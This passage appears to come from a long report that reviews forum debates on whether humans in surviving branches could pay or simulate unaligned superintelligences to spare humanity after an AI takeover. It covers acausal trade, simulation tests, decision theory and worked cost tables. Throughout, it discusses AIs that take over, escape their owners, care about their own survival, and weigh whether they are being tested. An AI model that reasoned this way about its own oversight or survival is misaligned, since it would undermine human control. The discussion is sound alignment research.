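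Whoever is right, Soares thinks it would be misleading to call such a rescue humanity saving itself. He compared it to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would have done the same if he were big and strong. Even if that is true, Soares argued, the child deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for distant aliens, but not for worlds containing genetic copies of people alive today, because he expects their decisions to be fairly strongly correlated with ours.

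### Civilisations that fail together

An insurance pool works badly if all its members suffer the same disaster. Aliens have their own politics and history, but the mathematics and computer science are the same everywhere. If those are what make alignment hard, adding more civilisations like ours to the pool doesn't help, because they all fail in the same cases.

Soares thinks it quite likely that if our world is lost, almost no others will survive to pay for it. In many of the worlds where he expects humanity to die, dath ilan, a fictional and more competent civilization, could have solved the problem, but Earth wasn't close. In such a world, a pool of aliens who look about as doomed as we do would be little better than a pool of every human branch since about 10,000 BC. He doubts that even 1% of those human branches survive if ours fails.

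A few competent members would greatly reduce the price. Suppose that when alignment is hard, half of the most competent 1% of the pool succeed, while the other 99% succeed with a measure of only 2⁻⁷⁵. Then 0.5% of the pool survives, and each survivor pays about 16,000 shares, or one part in 500,000 of its universe. Without the competent members, the price per survivor would be about 400 trillion universes (own arithmetic, assuming every member's universe is the same size).

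But the competent members would be making almost the entire payment. If they insured only each other, they would pay 80 shares each, so admitting the rest makes their payment 200 times higher (own arithmetic). They could easily give that much, but they might not choose to once they knew how competent they were.

Civilisations could also try to avoid failing together. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* links to a 2025 post whose title asks whether civilisations should randomise if one survivor can rescue the others. Suppose there are a thousand plausible ways to align an AI and only one works. If every branch tries the method that looks best and it is wrong, nearly all of them fail. If each branch lets a quantum event choose the method, one in a thousand succeeds and can rescue the rest for about 80,000 shares (own arithmetic). But if the favourite method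 would have worked, each branch that randomises gives up almost certain success for a one-in-a-thousand chance.

### Trading with someone who never existed

Another reply to Soares is that the surviving world doesn't have to exist. Greenblatt compared the insurance to a version of Nesov's game that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin toss. The digit is the same in every branch, whereas a tossed coin may have landed the other way in some branch.

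Suppose two civilisations can make a deal before either has calculated a certain digit of pi. If the digit is odd, only the first will align its AI, and if it is even, only the second will. Each would want to agree that whichever succeeds will help the other. When the first civilisation finds that the digit is odd, it also learns that its partner could never have succeeded. An updateless agent still helps, because the agreement looked good before anyone knew the digit.

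A commenter under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* applied this to humanity. The aligned AI that humanity would have built, had it succeeded, would make the deal. If humanity was always going to fail, that AI exists in almost no branch. Aliens who trade only with partners that exist would ignore it, but those who judge from an earlier state of knowledge would treat it as a partner with perhaps a 15% chance of existing, and 2⁻⁷⁵ would drop out of the calculation. At 15%, the break-even price is about 450 whole shares (own arithmetic).

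The commenter gave two reasons why aliens might want such partners. Someone desperate to avoid extinction may offer very good terms, and a trader who considers partners that might not exist has more offers to choose from. But the trader will often get nothing back, so the offer has to be good enough to make up for that risk. An alien that was itself looking for insurance might therefore prefer partners it knew to be real.

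The commenter also answered Soares's worry about ignoring your own competence. Humanity might be too incompetent to solve alignment, but an aligned AI would reason well whatever the failings of the people who built it, so it could set aside how likely they were to succeed without damaging its own judgement. Aliens could take into account everything about humanity's physical history up to roughly the present and leave out only the logical facts, much like an unknown digit of pi, that determine whether a civilisation with that history succeeds.

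This reply works only for agents who give weight to worlds they know are impossible. Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, said that he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to act as if he cared about other worlds. Wei Dai was puzzled that someone with those values would sometimes want to bind their later self, who knows more about which world is real. DiGiovanni answered that the later self has different incentives because it knows more.

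Even if aliens are willing to trade with partners that never existed, they might not trade with the aligned AI that humanity could have built. They could have better uses for their resources, or it could take too much effort to find us among the civilisations that might have existed. The aligned AI might also restrict their use of its payment so much that the payment would be worth little to them.

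Allowing for these problems, the commenter guessed that humanity had a 30% chance of largely surviving a misaligned AI through some kind of insurance trade, provided it hadn't already survived in some way that took fewer resources. If those other ways saved humanity in half of losing worlds, insurance would save it in only another 15% of them (own arithmetic).

Greenblatt's guess, which he called a wild one, was that insurance had a 35% chance of mattering at all on his own view of the risk from AI and a 20% chance on Soares's, assuming kindness alone didn't already provide most of what was needed. Soares expected the insurance payments to be tiny compared with other offers an AI might receive, such as those from aliens who wanted to buy stored copies of human minds.

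## Paying an AI whose goals are unknown

People in a winning world don't know what the AI in a losing world wanted. Soares pointed out in 2022 that if 1% of humanity's branches survive, the other 99% would end in many different ways. Perhaps 1% would fill up with paperclips, 1% with giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors would struggle to work out what had killed everyone elsewhere, and offering paperclips to an AI that wanted obelisks would give it nothing it values.

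A commenter under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* supposed that it takes 100 bits, or the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, to specify which goal an AI from Earth ended up with. That makes 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals, so the winners would need 2¹⁰⁰ simulations, each with its own payment of ten planets. The commenter took 2¹⁰⁰ to be about 10³³, but it is closer to 10³⁰, so the total is about 10³¹ planets. Their mass would still be at least a thousand times that of all the stars in the reachable universe (own arithmetic).

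### Paying each goal in proportion

An AI with a given goal takes over in only a few of the losing worlds, so on average it gives up very little by sparing people and needs very little in return. The commenter had assumed that every possible AI needs a full payment from every winning world.

Suppose AIs with a certain goal take over in a fraction *f* of losing worlds. Sparing people loses them *c* in a fraction (1 − *p*) × *f* of all worlds. If payment is certain and there is no margin, each winning world has to spend this much on that goal:

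f × c × (1 − p) ÷ p

The fractions for all the goals add up to one, so the payments add up to *c* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. However many goals there are, this total equals the payment needed when every AI wants paperclips.

Suppose there are a hundred equally likely worlds, and sparing humanity costs an AI 200 galaxies, Matolcsi's upper limit. In ten of these worlds, humanity aligns its AI. In the other ninety, AIs that want paperclips, obelisks or corkscrews take over.

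| Goal | Losing worlds | Galaxies these AIs give up in total | Galaxies each winning world spends on the goal | Galaxies spent in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 45 | 9,000 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Obelisks | 27 | 5,400 | 540 | 5,400 |
| Corkscrews | 18 | 3,600 | 360 | 3,600 |
| All three | 90 | 18,000 | 1,800 | 18,000 |

(Own arithmetic.)

Each winning world gives away 1,800 galaxies, or 720 whole shares, just as it would if all ninety AIs wanted paperclips. With 2¹⁰⁰ equally common goals, the total would be the same, but each goal would get only about 140 billion tonnes of matter, roughly the mass of a small asteroid (own arithmetic).

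Matolcsi replies to the commenter that the winners don't need to make 2¹⁰⁰ separate payments, which would be impractical. They can "spin a big quantum wheel" and trade with whichever AI comes up. In the example, the wheel lands on paperclips 50% of the time, obelisks 30% and corkscrews 20%. Because the wheel is quantum, each result happens in its own branch, with measure equal to its probability. About five of the ten winning worlds then spend all 1,800 galaxies on paperclips, for the same total of 9,000. A paperclip maximiser with linear values is indifferent between getting a little in every winning world and a lot in a few of them.

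Turchin made a similar argument about bringing back the dead. If you wrote a random file hoping it described one particular dead person, you would almost certainly fail. But if people in every branch did the same, somebody would produce the right file, and yours might describe a person someone else was looking for. In the same way, he thought, a guess that was wrong about our AI's goals would be right about those of another AI.

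An AI with diminishing returns would prefer the winners to divide the payment among the possible goals. Suppose all three AIs value what they have in each world by its square root, as in the earlier example where an AI accepts about 4 million stars. If the winners pick one goal at random, they still need about 4 million stars. If they divide the stars among all three goals in every winning world, about 1.5 million in total are enough (own arithmetic), because the first stars an AI gets are worth more to it than later ones.

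Matolcsi thought the wheel relied on there being many branches. Another commenter replied that the argument should work without them, as long as the AI is roughly updateless and starts with reasonable beliefs about which worlds are possible. Matolcsi deferred to this, though he was a little worried that he had the argument wrong. If he did, he said, he would go back to simulations, in which the winners create an AI, see what it wants and pay it with that. He couldn't see what Soares's objection would mean in that case.

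Habryka's trade may require the simulations anyway, because someone has to find out how common each goal is. Matolcsi expects the winners to do this by simulating how AIs come about, which he thinks would be easy for them. When Habryka called the simulations a distraction from the trade, Matolcsi asked how else he planned to learn what AIs want and which of them spare people. Matolcsi thought it about 50% likely that learning this requires some sort of simulation, which would make the two proposals equivalent.

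### When the winners misjudge the proportions

Suppose the winners in the example think corkscrew AIs account for 10% of takeovers, when the true figure is 20%. They set aside 180 galaxies for corkscrews instead of 360. A corkscrew AI that knows the true figure will refuse, and people in its eighteen worlds die. To get it to accept without correcting their estimate, the winners would have to double the total payment to 3,600 galaxies. In general, if they underestimate how common a goal is by a factor of *k*, they need to multiply the total payment by *k*.

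Errors like this partly cancel out. If the winners give too little to corkscrews, they give too much to something else, and a tenfold margin covers any goal they underestimate by up to a factor of ten. They have a much bigger problem if most of the payment goes to goals that no AI anywhere has. If 3,000 goals look equally plausible to them but only three ever occur, each in a third of takeovers, then each of those three should get 600 of 1,800 galaxies. An even split among all 3,000 gives each goal only 0.6 of a galaxy, so the winners would have to multiply the total by a thousand to give the three real goals enough (own arithmetic).

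Soares thought the winners would make this mistake on an enormous scale. The winners he had in mind were distant relatives of humanity, whose history split from ours long ago and who want to rescue civilisations that died. They can easily imagine plausible dead civilisations, but they need to find the ones that really existed.

He compared this to a gas released from the corner of a box. Long afterwards, you can measure the pressure and temperature and describe a plausible arrangement of the particles. But if you ran time backwards, the true arrangement would gather back in the corner, while hardly any of the other plausible ones would. To find the true one, you would need to know far more than you can measure. Starting your reconstruction ten minutes earlier barely helps, because the gas had already spread out by then. By analogy, the winners might have to simulate history from the Big Bang.

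The survivors who know exactly which AI to pay cannot help either. Soares argued that by the time people have the AI's code, it is too late for nearly all of them.

Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits, and each extra bit doubles *k*. Soares guessed that a distant branch of humanity could use the resources of whole stars on the problem and still have more than 50 bits of uncertainty beyond what physics itself leaves open. He thought they could very easily end up with 1,000 bits.

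| Leftover bits | Factor *k* | Payment from each winning world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 whole shares |
| 3 | 8 | 5,760 shares |
| 10 | about 1,000 | about 740,000 shares |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 755 million shares |
| 23 | about 8 million | about 6 billion shares |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | about 100 million universes |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10²⁹⁴ universes |

(Own arithmetic, with a 10% chance of success, Matolcsi's ceiling, certain payment and no margin.)

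Even if the sparing cost were only one part in a trillion, 50 bits would raise the price to about 10,000 universes (own arithmetic).

These guesses probably overstate the difficulty of paying an AI, though, because they cover everything about a lost civilisation. A paperclip maximiser doesn't care whether the winners guessed the right species or century, provided they make paperclips. If 100 bits are enough to describe any goal, as the commenter supposed, the winners can't be wrong about a goal by more than 100 bits, even if they pay for every goal equally. An error of 100 bits would still be far too large, but this limit rules out an error of 1,000 bits.

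### Whether the AI knows any better

Matolcsi's main reply was that the winners' ignorance matters only if the AI knows more than they do. He saw no reason why a young AI would know better than a civilisation with galaxies of computers which worlds really occur.

Matolcsi imagined a universe with only two AIs. One wants paperclips and lives in the real world, and the other wants corkscrews and lives in a simulation run by aliens. God tells them both that one of them is in a simulation. The simulated one will get ten real planets if it gives up a planet, while the real one will get nothing in return. Neither can tell which it is, so he expects both to give up a planet. The aliens therefore get the paperclip maximiser to cooperate without having considered that an AI might want paperclips.

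Soares answered that the example depends on God's announcement, which makes the two possibilities equally likely. Without it, an AI would seem to be in an ordinary branch of history. It could instead be in a simulation, but the winners could have run any of 2ᴺ simulations, where *N* is their uncertainty in bits, so the chance that they ran this one is tiny unless they ran a vast number.

Matolcsi thought the AI should apply the same discount to the real world, because it doesn't know which sorts of world really occur either. Suppose evolved life succeeds in half of all branches and runs two simulations each time. An AI that knows only this should think there is a two-thirds chance that it is in a simulation. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet, that its makers have two eyes, and that one maker is called Sam Altman. Each fact is as surprising in a simulation as in reality,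 so the AI should stay at two-thirds.

Another commenter objected by describing an ideal reasoner that considers every computer program that could produce what it sees and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program for a simulated world has to pick out a simulation as well as the branch containing it, so it is longer than a program for a real world, which only has to pick out a branch, and the reasoner gives it less weight. Soares agreed. He also acknowledged that a step in his own argument was shaky, because no AI could do the calculation that would confirm it was in an ordinary branch, and nobody has a proper theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason about this.

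In the example with 3,000 goals, an AI that knows no more than the winners thinks its goal is behind one takeover in 3,000, so it accepts 0.6 of a galaxy. If it could work out that its goal was one of the three real ones, it would want 600 galaxies. In the simulated version, ten winning worlds each run one simulation with a goal picked at random. The less-informed AI then puts its chance of being simulated at 10%, which is just enough for it to accept 1,800 galaxies. An AI that knew its goal was one of the three would put that chance at about one in 9,000 (own arithmetic).

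### The bet and the concession

By this point their argument had stalled, and Matolcsi was frustrated enough to offer a $100 bet on which of them a panel of judges would side with. Soares was willing, but he conceded two points to Matolcsi while they were settling the terms in private, and they never went through with the bet.

Soares first conceded that the simulators' uncertainty need not count against them. They may not know which civilisations really fell, but their simulations run on real machines in a branch with plenty of measure, so a simulated AI isn't improbable. The simulators could also avoid guessing by looking for alien species nearby, waiting until one was about to launch an unaligned AI, and using that AI as their sample.

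Soares also conceded that even very uncertain simulators can trade, as long as their simulations are convincing. Unaligned AIs as a group control more if they all accept the trade, so an AI that can't tell whether it is simulated does better on average by accepting. His condition was that the AIs must not be able to predict any difference between the goals of simulated AIs and those of real ones.

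He called his claim that simulators couldn't concentrate on sufficiently real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect".

A third commenter thought Soares had given up too easily. The commenter argued that if the simulators are so uncertain, most of the worlds they consider possible never occur anywhere, so most of their simulations should look noticeably different from real history. An ideal reasoner could check whether any simulator had run a world exactly like its own and, if none had, correctly conclude that its world was real. The commenter admitted that this required telling a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited mind can do.

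Soares partly agreed. He thought it would be pretty hard to fool a superintelligence about this, even for another superintelligence, unless the simulators interfered heavily with its thoughts. If they couldn't fool it, they could buy much less. But he considered the point moot, since they could still use real aliens.

His condition seems to me the crux, and a young AI probably meets it. An AI that has only just taken over knows its own goals but hasn't had time to learn everyone else's. This gives Matolcsi another reason to want the commitment early. In the version without simulations, the AI may be much more mature when it decides. The trade then depends on whether the AI is updateless about what it has learned, including the fact that AIs like it exist.

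Soares still held that the scheme reduces to a simpler one, which he called "sale to local aliens". If the simulators are going to use real aliens, they don't need to hide. They can ask any AI they meet whether it kept a copy of the species that built it, and buy the copy for a star. An AI that expects such customers has a reason to keep copies. But Soares thought this would make the future weird rather than nice, because other buyers may want humans for strange purposes.

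He also noticed that people who say they would rescue aliens this way rarely add "only if the aliens would have done the same for us". That sounds to him like kindness, not a binding trade, and he sees no guarantee that whoever buys us will be kind. However, he withdrew his earlier suggestion that almost no aliens would buy us because they felt obliged to. Matolcsi still wanted some simulations to have invented inhabitants, to protect people in places where an AI eventually finds no friendly aliens within reach.

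### Goals the winners would not want to serve

Paperclips are harmless, but Matolcsi thinks an AI trained on human data may well have strong preferences about people or other sentient beings. If it wants to fill space with rats on heroin, he would pay it as he would a paperclip maximiser. Other AIs might want something so bad that giving them ten planets would be an atrocity. Still others might care only about the particular humans in their own world, and would lose interest if they learned that those humans were actors.

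He would offer such an AI a substitute. If it commits to leaving people on Earth alone, the winners promise to look honestly for a deal that they find morally acceptable and that the AI considers as good as having its way on ten planets. In his example, the AI loves hunting foxes. It might get thirty planets instead of ten if it hunts only robot foxes without feelings, which it finds less authentic but still enjoys.

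Substitutes increase the payment only for the AIs that need them. If the corkscrew AIs in the earlier example wanted fox hunts and needed three times as much, the winners would spend 1,080 galaxies on them instead of 360, and the total would rise from 1,800 to 2,520 (own arithmetic). If nobody can find a substitute for an AI's goal, the winners pay it nothing, and an AI that predicts this may destroy Earth. Matolcsi accepts that this could happen.

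Matolcsi also describes an AI that is constantly miserable but wants to stay on so it can turn the universe into paperclips. The winners would refuse to create such an AI, because his rule is that everyone they create should end up glad to exist. If one arose in the real world, it could therefore infer that it wasn't in a simulation and might kill everyone. Matolcsi would rather accept this risk than break the rule, and he thinks such an AI is quite unlikely. Winners who could predict the AI's behavior without creating it would avoid the problem, because they could make the paperclips without bringing it into existence.

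### Choosing whom to trade with first

The AI also has to guess who might pay it and what they want. In April 2025, Matolcsi discussed this with a commenter who hoped to trade even with beings in logically impossible worlds. Matolcsi asked why an AI should then spare humans rather than octopuses, or rocks, since the simulators might be crystal people who hate anyone breaking rocks.

The commenter proposed being kind to every weaker agent, since about 10²² stars leave plenty of room. Matolcsi replied that there is room for humans and mosquitoes, but not for everything that might count as an agent, or for every agent that might have existed. He also said he did not know how to please beings in an impossible world, such as one where 2 + 2 = 5.

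Matolcsi suggested starting with a small group of partners that nearly all its members would recognise as the obvious choice, even if they couldn't talk to each other. For example, the first deal could be among the winners of the AI race, both human groups and unaligned AIs, in all the branches that have split off since ChatGPT came out. Once they had an agreement, they could trade as a bloc with branches that split off earlier, then with worlds where other facts are different, and finally with impossible worlds. He expected each step to be harder and less effective than the last. He credited much of this idea to a conversation with Richard Ngo. He said he would now write many things in his 2024 post differently, but still mostly stood by it because trade between nearby branches seemed a workable first step.

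Relying on survivors who split off recently makes the AIs' goals easier to guess, but there may be very few of them to pay. In the earlier example with invented survival rates, survivors who split off five years ago couldn't pay enough even if they knew exactly what every AI wants. Those who split off 50 years ago could underestimate how common a goal is by a factor of 11 million, or about 23 bits, before the price exceeded everything they had (own arithmetic).

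## Why an AI would accept or refuse the offer

Even if people in winning worlds know what an AI wants and have the resources to provide it, the AI may not accept the deal. Two paperclip maximisers could respond differently to the same offer if one considers only the effects of its actions and the other follows whatever policy looked best in advance. Other AIs might care more about their own survival than about paperclips, or might not take the arguments for the deal seriously.

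### An AI that considers only what its acts cause

An AI that follows causal decision theory can accept only if it thinks it might be in a simulation, where sparing people could lead to a reward. Its answer then depends on how likely it thinks this is and how large the reward would be.

Matolcsi expects a young AI to consider who would want to simulate Earth on the verge of superintelligence. The obvious candidates are the descendants of such an Earth, either humans or the AIs that replaced them, and he thinks the humans would have at least as good a reason as the AIs would. The AI would then have to guess what the simulators want, which he considers a normal prediction problem, like working out during training which answers people will approve of.

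If many kinds of simulator with different aims seemed equally likely, the AI might disregard them all and do what it wanted anyway. Matolcsi thinks this is possible but unlikely. Readers of the forum post *Alignment by default* similarly objected that some simulators might reward an AI for wiping out humanity. The author replied that it is easy to see why someone would test whether an AI spares its creators, but very hard to see why anyone would test for the opposite.

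The author also suggests that a very small chance of being in such a test would be enough, and puts it at 4.5 parts in 10 billion, Earth's share of the Sun's output. But this holds only if passing the test is worth as much to the AI as everything it could get in the real world. A paperclip maximiser offered ten times what it gives up would need the chance to be above one in eleven.

One commenter guessed that a young AI should put the chance of being in a simulation at 10% or more, which is just enough, but gave only a 10% chance that sparing people would make any difference in a simulation. With both chances at 10%, the reward would have to be 90 times what the AI gives up (own arithmetic).

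A reader of *Alignment by default* pointed out that an AI would also have to weigh the tiny chance of being in a simulation against other tiny chances, such as the risk of a rival AI or a nearby supernova. The reader thought these worries would not matter to an AI that could quickly take total control of the solar system.

### An AI that wants to survive

An AI that cares mainly about its own survival can have reason to spare humanity even if there is only a very small chance that doing so will save it. If it is in a simulation, its survival may depend on the simulators' approval. If it has really taken over, sparing people means giving up only the slight extra safety it would get from killing everyone. Suppose killing everyone would lower its risk of destruction by one in a million. It should spare them if there is more than about a one-in-a-million chance that doing so will save it (own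 arithmetic).

The number of simulations matters a lot to this AI because each extra one makes it more likely that the AI is in a simulation. The winners can offer survival in every simulation they run, since keeping the AI running takes hardly any resources. If alignment has a 10% chance of success, the AI has a 10% chance of being simulated when each winning world runs one simulation, and a 99% chance when each runs a thousand (own arithmetic).

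A causal AI with linear values can be paid only if some simulations exist, but beyond that it cares only about the total payment. If it has diminishing returns, the number of simulations also matters. Suppose the value it places on what it personally receives is the square root of the amount, and the winners have 100 stars to give. They could give all 100 to one simulated AI, or one star each to 100 simulated AIs. As long as simulations are rare compared with real takeovers, the second plan makes the AI about 100 times more likely to receive something, and one star is worth a tenth as much to it as 100 stars. The second plan is therefore about ten times as attractive to the AI (own arithmetic).

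### Why prediction may be enough

An updateless AI with linear values doesn't need to know whether it is in a simulation, because it counts paperclips across all the worlds it might end up in. Simulating its choice a thousand times produces no more paperclips than simulating it once, unless the winners also pay more. The trade requires only that the winners can tell, by any method, whether the AI would spare people in return for payment, and that the AI can tell whether they would pay.

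This is why Greenblatt thinks the winners could simply predict what the AI would do. Habryka thinks Matolcsi's post would have been better if it had ended after explaining acausal trade, because simulating an AI millions of times wouldn't work. He objects to using many copies to persuade an AI that it is probably one of them, but not to each side modelling the other to coordinate.

Greenblatt points out that prediction might also avoid the moral problem of creating conscious beings in simulations. Matolcsi is unsure whether anyone could accurately predict such a complex mind without in effect running it and creating its experiences.

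His main reason for keeping the simulations is that the first AI to take over may not reason ideally. He found it odd that other commenters were so confident it would be an updateless maximiser of expected value. It might follow causal decision theory, which he considers very common among humans. Habryka disagreed, noting that people often resist a single threat even when resisting would leave them worse off, whereas causal decision theory recommends giving in.

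Human behaviour is weak evidence about an AI, and it isn't clear that training would favour either kind of reasoning. Some reinforcement learning algorithms produce agents that act like causal decision theorists in problems like Newcomb's. Such an agent could still do well if it anticipated the problem, because it could commit to taking only the closed box before the predictor examined it.

A causal AI might be able to trade without simulations in the same way. Before anyone has won, it could commit to sparing people if it ever takes over. In branches where people keep control, they could examine its code, find the commitment and reward the AI, so the commitment would have caused the reward. But the AI would need to commit early enough, and people would need to be able to tell a real commitment from a fake one.

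Soares objected that if a plan depends on an AI being irrational in one particular way, someone has to make it irrational in that way, which he thinks is about as hard as aligning it. But Matolcsi only wants the offer to work if such an AI happens to be built, and doesn't propose building one. He also tries to make each part of the offer appeal to an updateless AI.

### An AI that dismisses the argument

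An AI might refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with this attitude couldn't carry out a plot complicated enough to escape its owners and take over the world. But he notes that some people are very shrewd about politics and deception yet would never act on a simulation argument.

One commenter suggested that an AI might simply refuse the offer, whatever the argument for accepting it. The commenter was reminded of the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if a clever proof showed he should let angry seagulls peck out his eyes, he would just not do it. Another reader replied that sparing people is in the AI's interest because it gets more that way. The first commenter answered that this was true if you accepted many assumptions, "Or it could just not do that." Matolcsi was very sympathetic to this objection and called it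 one of the most serious potential ones.

Another commenter thought people were confused about how to reason about simulations and were assuming an AI would share their confusion. Greenblatt answered that the offer doesn't rely on confusing the AI, and that the AI gets more resources on average by accepting. The commenter then compared the trade to a bet on a coin offered by someone who has already seen how it landed.

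The comparison to betting against someone who has seen the coin doesn't quite fit. That person can choose to offer only bets that you will lose. The simulators know that their AI is in a simulation, but they pay it if it complies. The AI that loses out is the one in the real world, and nobody there has offered it anything.

More broadly, a third commenter doubted that acausal trade would be part of a superintelligence's view of the world, even if forum writers were right that this view would be strange. The commenter compared them to physicists before 2012, who correctly expected to find the Higgs boson. Those physicists also expected other new particles and wrote thousands of papers about them, but only the Higgs appeared.

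### Whether the offer is a threat

Soares argued that an AI that cares about the average quality of its experiences across all its copies should treat the simulations as a threat. If everyone knew it would refuse, nobody would have a reason to simulate it, and its experiences would be better on average.

Suppose an AI would rate its life at 100 if it ruled a universe, 10 if it was confined to a server and 50 if the winners rewarded it. With no simulated copies, its average is 100. When the winners add nine copies, the average falls to 19 if the copies all refuse and to about 55 if they all cooperate. An AI that cares about its average does better if nobody simulates it, so it has a reason to be known for refusing. An AI that adds up its experiences would welcome the copies, because its total rises from 100 to 190 if they refuse and to about 550 if they cooperate. These ratings are invented,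 and the arithmetic is this report's own.

Matolcsi replied that he isn't threatening anyone. A paperclip maximiser that refuses the offer loses no paperclips because of it, and he thinks AIs with most possible goals would be glad that the winners had created simulated versions of them. His rule that every simulated AI should end up glad to exist is partly meant to keep the offer from counting as a threat. Nelson's 2007 plan to shut down copies that refused was much closer to a threat.

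Habryka also warned that more mature superintelligences would probably retaliate against anyone who fooled young ones. Matolcsi answered that he wasn't trying to get AIs to act against their own interests. That fairly describes the basic trade, but not his idea of making simulated AIs underestimate humanity's chances so that real ones distrust their own estimates.

### Whether anyone could exploit such an AI

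A commenter under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* argued that an AI that accepted this sort of reasoning would be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward later. You almost certainly won't get the reward, but if it is large enough, even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than the wallet. The commenter thought that others would quickly exploit an AI that fell for this, so it would never take over the world.

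A careful AI could refuse to act on extremely small probabilities, and so turn the mugger down, but still accept Matolcsi's offer. A mugger can make up for any lack of credibility by promising more, whereas Matolcsi offers a limited payment and wants the AI to think it quite likely.

Greenblatt thinks the worry is sound for an AI that cares about resources but gives them away just because it has many simulated copies. Every civilisation could run copies and make demands, and they would compete until making a demand used as many resources as it brought in, so humans would get no special bargain. He concludes that people should focus on trades that benefit both sides.

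Matolcsi suggested that even an AI like this might spare people, because the first simulators it thought of would quite plausibly be successful humans. Their request would come first, and any foolish deals the AI made afterwards might not matter. That would work only if its commitment to leave humans alone was strong enough to survive those later deals.

### Counter-simulations

Bushnaq's counter-simulations, in which a victorious AI lets young AIs kill people freely, don't give a paperclip maximiser much reason to kill anyone. Even if these simulations contained about 99% of all simulated AIs, as in the earlier example, AIs in simulations run by humans would still outnumber AIs that had really taken over by about a thousand to one (own arithmetic).

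The AI's own simulations have no effect on which choice is better, because nobody in them rewards it for sparing people or penalises it for killing them. The choice depends on the ratio of the thousand AIs that might earn a reward to the one that would lose real resources, and these counter-simulations don't change that ratio.

Such offers could still work on an AI that ignored any possibility below 1%. They could also work if the AI rewarded its simulated selves for killing people, but then the AI would have to outbid the humans.

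Matolcsi was less sure about an AI that wanted only to survive. Such an AI might conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy live forever. He said he didn't know how to reason about this, but he thought sparing people would still be worthwhile for the AI, because it would take very little and would noticeably improve the AI's chance of survival if humans were running the simulation.

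### Other bidders

If people can reward AIs for sparing humans, others can reward them for doing something else. One commenter asked why a paperclip maximiser that had taken over in another world wouldn't also run simulations and reward AIs for making paperclips.

Matolcsi answered that few others value Earth in particular. He would give a whole galaxy in a winning world to keep Earth in a losing one. A paperclip maximiser places no special value on Earth, so it wouldn't match that offer. He suggested that two AIs with linear values might still find other deals, such as making objects that work as both paperclips and corkscrews if that was more efficient.

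Other evolved species might be stronger rivals, since they could care about particular animals on Earth. A commenter imagined that, from the Triassic onwards, early relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of producing a friendly superintelligence, while humans had a 0.01% chance. The descendants of those relatives would then control 2,000 times as much of the possible future as humans (own arithmetic). The commenter thought crows and whales might also have successors with something to offer.

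Matolcsi doubted that such successors would care much about their less intelligent relatives on our Earth, just as people care little more about baboons than about hippos. He also pointed out that no crow 50 million years ago was planning to reward primates for treating crows well. Humans who win, by contrast, will include people who lived through the danger and remember fearing that an AI would kill their families.

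A richer bidder is also not necessarily a problem, because an AI could leave humans on Earth and still build something for the crocodiles' descendants in another galaxy. People would be outbid only by someone who wanted Earth itself, wanted its inhabitants dead or wanted to use them for something they would hate. Greenblatt imagined aliens willing to spend a large fraction of their resources on rituals performed on the original civilisation. He doubted that they would win, and noted that if they wanted uploaded minds, the AI could copy those using almost no resources and satisfy several buyers, though people might object to what the aliens did with the copies.

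### Deciding before it can predict

Greenblatt worries that the trade could fail because the AI loses the most by sparing people early on, when it may still be poor at predicting what anyone in another world would do.

Suppose a young AI can't work out whether people in winning worlds would pay, so it assumes a 50% chance. It would assume the same whether they were all certain to pay or all certain to refuse. The winners can see that paying makes no difference to what the AI does, so they have no reason to pay. If the AI realises this, it should put the chance at close to zero and refuse. Simulations make the offer relevant to a causal AI, but they don't remove this problem, because a real AI's decision still depends on its estimate of whether the winners pay, and that estimate may not respond to what they actually do.

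Greenblatt suggested that a well-specified, binding commitment from humanity might be enough, because a young AI could take it into account without predicting how people would reason after they had won. But he thought people in other branches, or aliens, would have to make similar commitments for this to save anyone here.

Another commenter pointed out that the AI could also postpone the decision until it could model the winners properly. Its final choice would then depend on what the winners would really do, which gives them a reason to honour the offer. The young AI would only have to judge whether waiting was worthwhile. If the offer is ten times what the AI needs to break even, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that the offer is genuine exceeds 10% (own arithmetic).

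Most of what the AI gives up is the time lost at the start, which waiting doesn't recover. Once that delay is over, Matolcsi's original ten planets would be slightly more than enough if alignment had a 10% chance of success. But an AI that expected only ten planets wouldn't have waited, so the winners still have to compensate the AI for the delay (own arithmetic).

Waiting suits an updateless AI much better than a causal one, which has no reason to spare anyone once it is sure that its world is real. Matolcsi's rule that the AI must bind itself early is meant for causal AIs, but he admits that an AI may find it hard to rewrite its own goals reliably, since it would basically have to solve the alignment problem for itself. He would let it take as long as it needed, and thinks it should do this work before building smarter successors anyway. If it also did the work before sending out probes,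 sparing people in the meantime might add little to the delay.

An AI that wanted to keep its options open could instead kill everyone and store scans of their brains, which would presumably cause much less delay. One commenter thought scanning would take a lot of a very young AI's resources, so the AI might have to keep people alive until later, when it would have less use for their atoms. The commenter also suggested a space station with an apartment for every person, built from about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. That is a billionth of Earth's volume, or about 125 cubic metres per person (own arithmetic).

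## Asking for more than survival

People in winning worlds could ask an AI for much more than Earth, and the first additions would barely increase what they have to offer in return. An AI that spares people mostly gives up time, so it could hand over the rest of the solar system later for at most another one part in 10²⁰ of the reachable universe. Even the whole Milky Way would add less than half of one person's share (own arithmetic). A commenter under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* thought a trade leaving humans in eventual control of the solar system was "pretty doable".

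People could also ask the AI to leave the solar system at once and build its industry around another star. The nearest is just over four light years away, so the trip would take about 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light. At Ord's rate and even odds, compensating the AI for that delay would take a little under 70 whole shares, which is still within Matolcsi's ceiling. Compensation becomes a serious problem only when people ask for a noticeable fraction of the universe.

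| What people ask for | Fraction the AI gives up | Whole shares at a 50% chance of success | Whole shares at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 720 |
| Earth, and later the solar system | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 720 |
| Earth, and later the Milky Way | 1 in 100 million | just over 80 | 724 |
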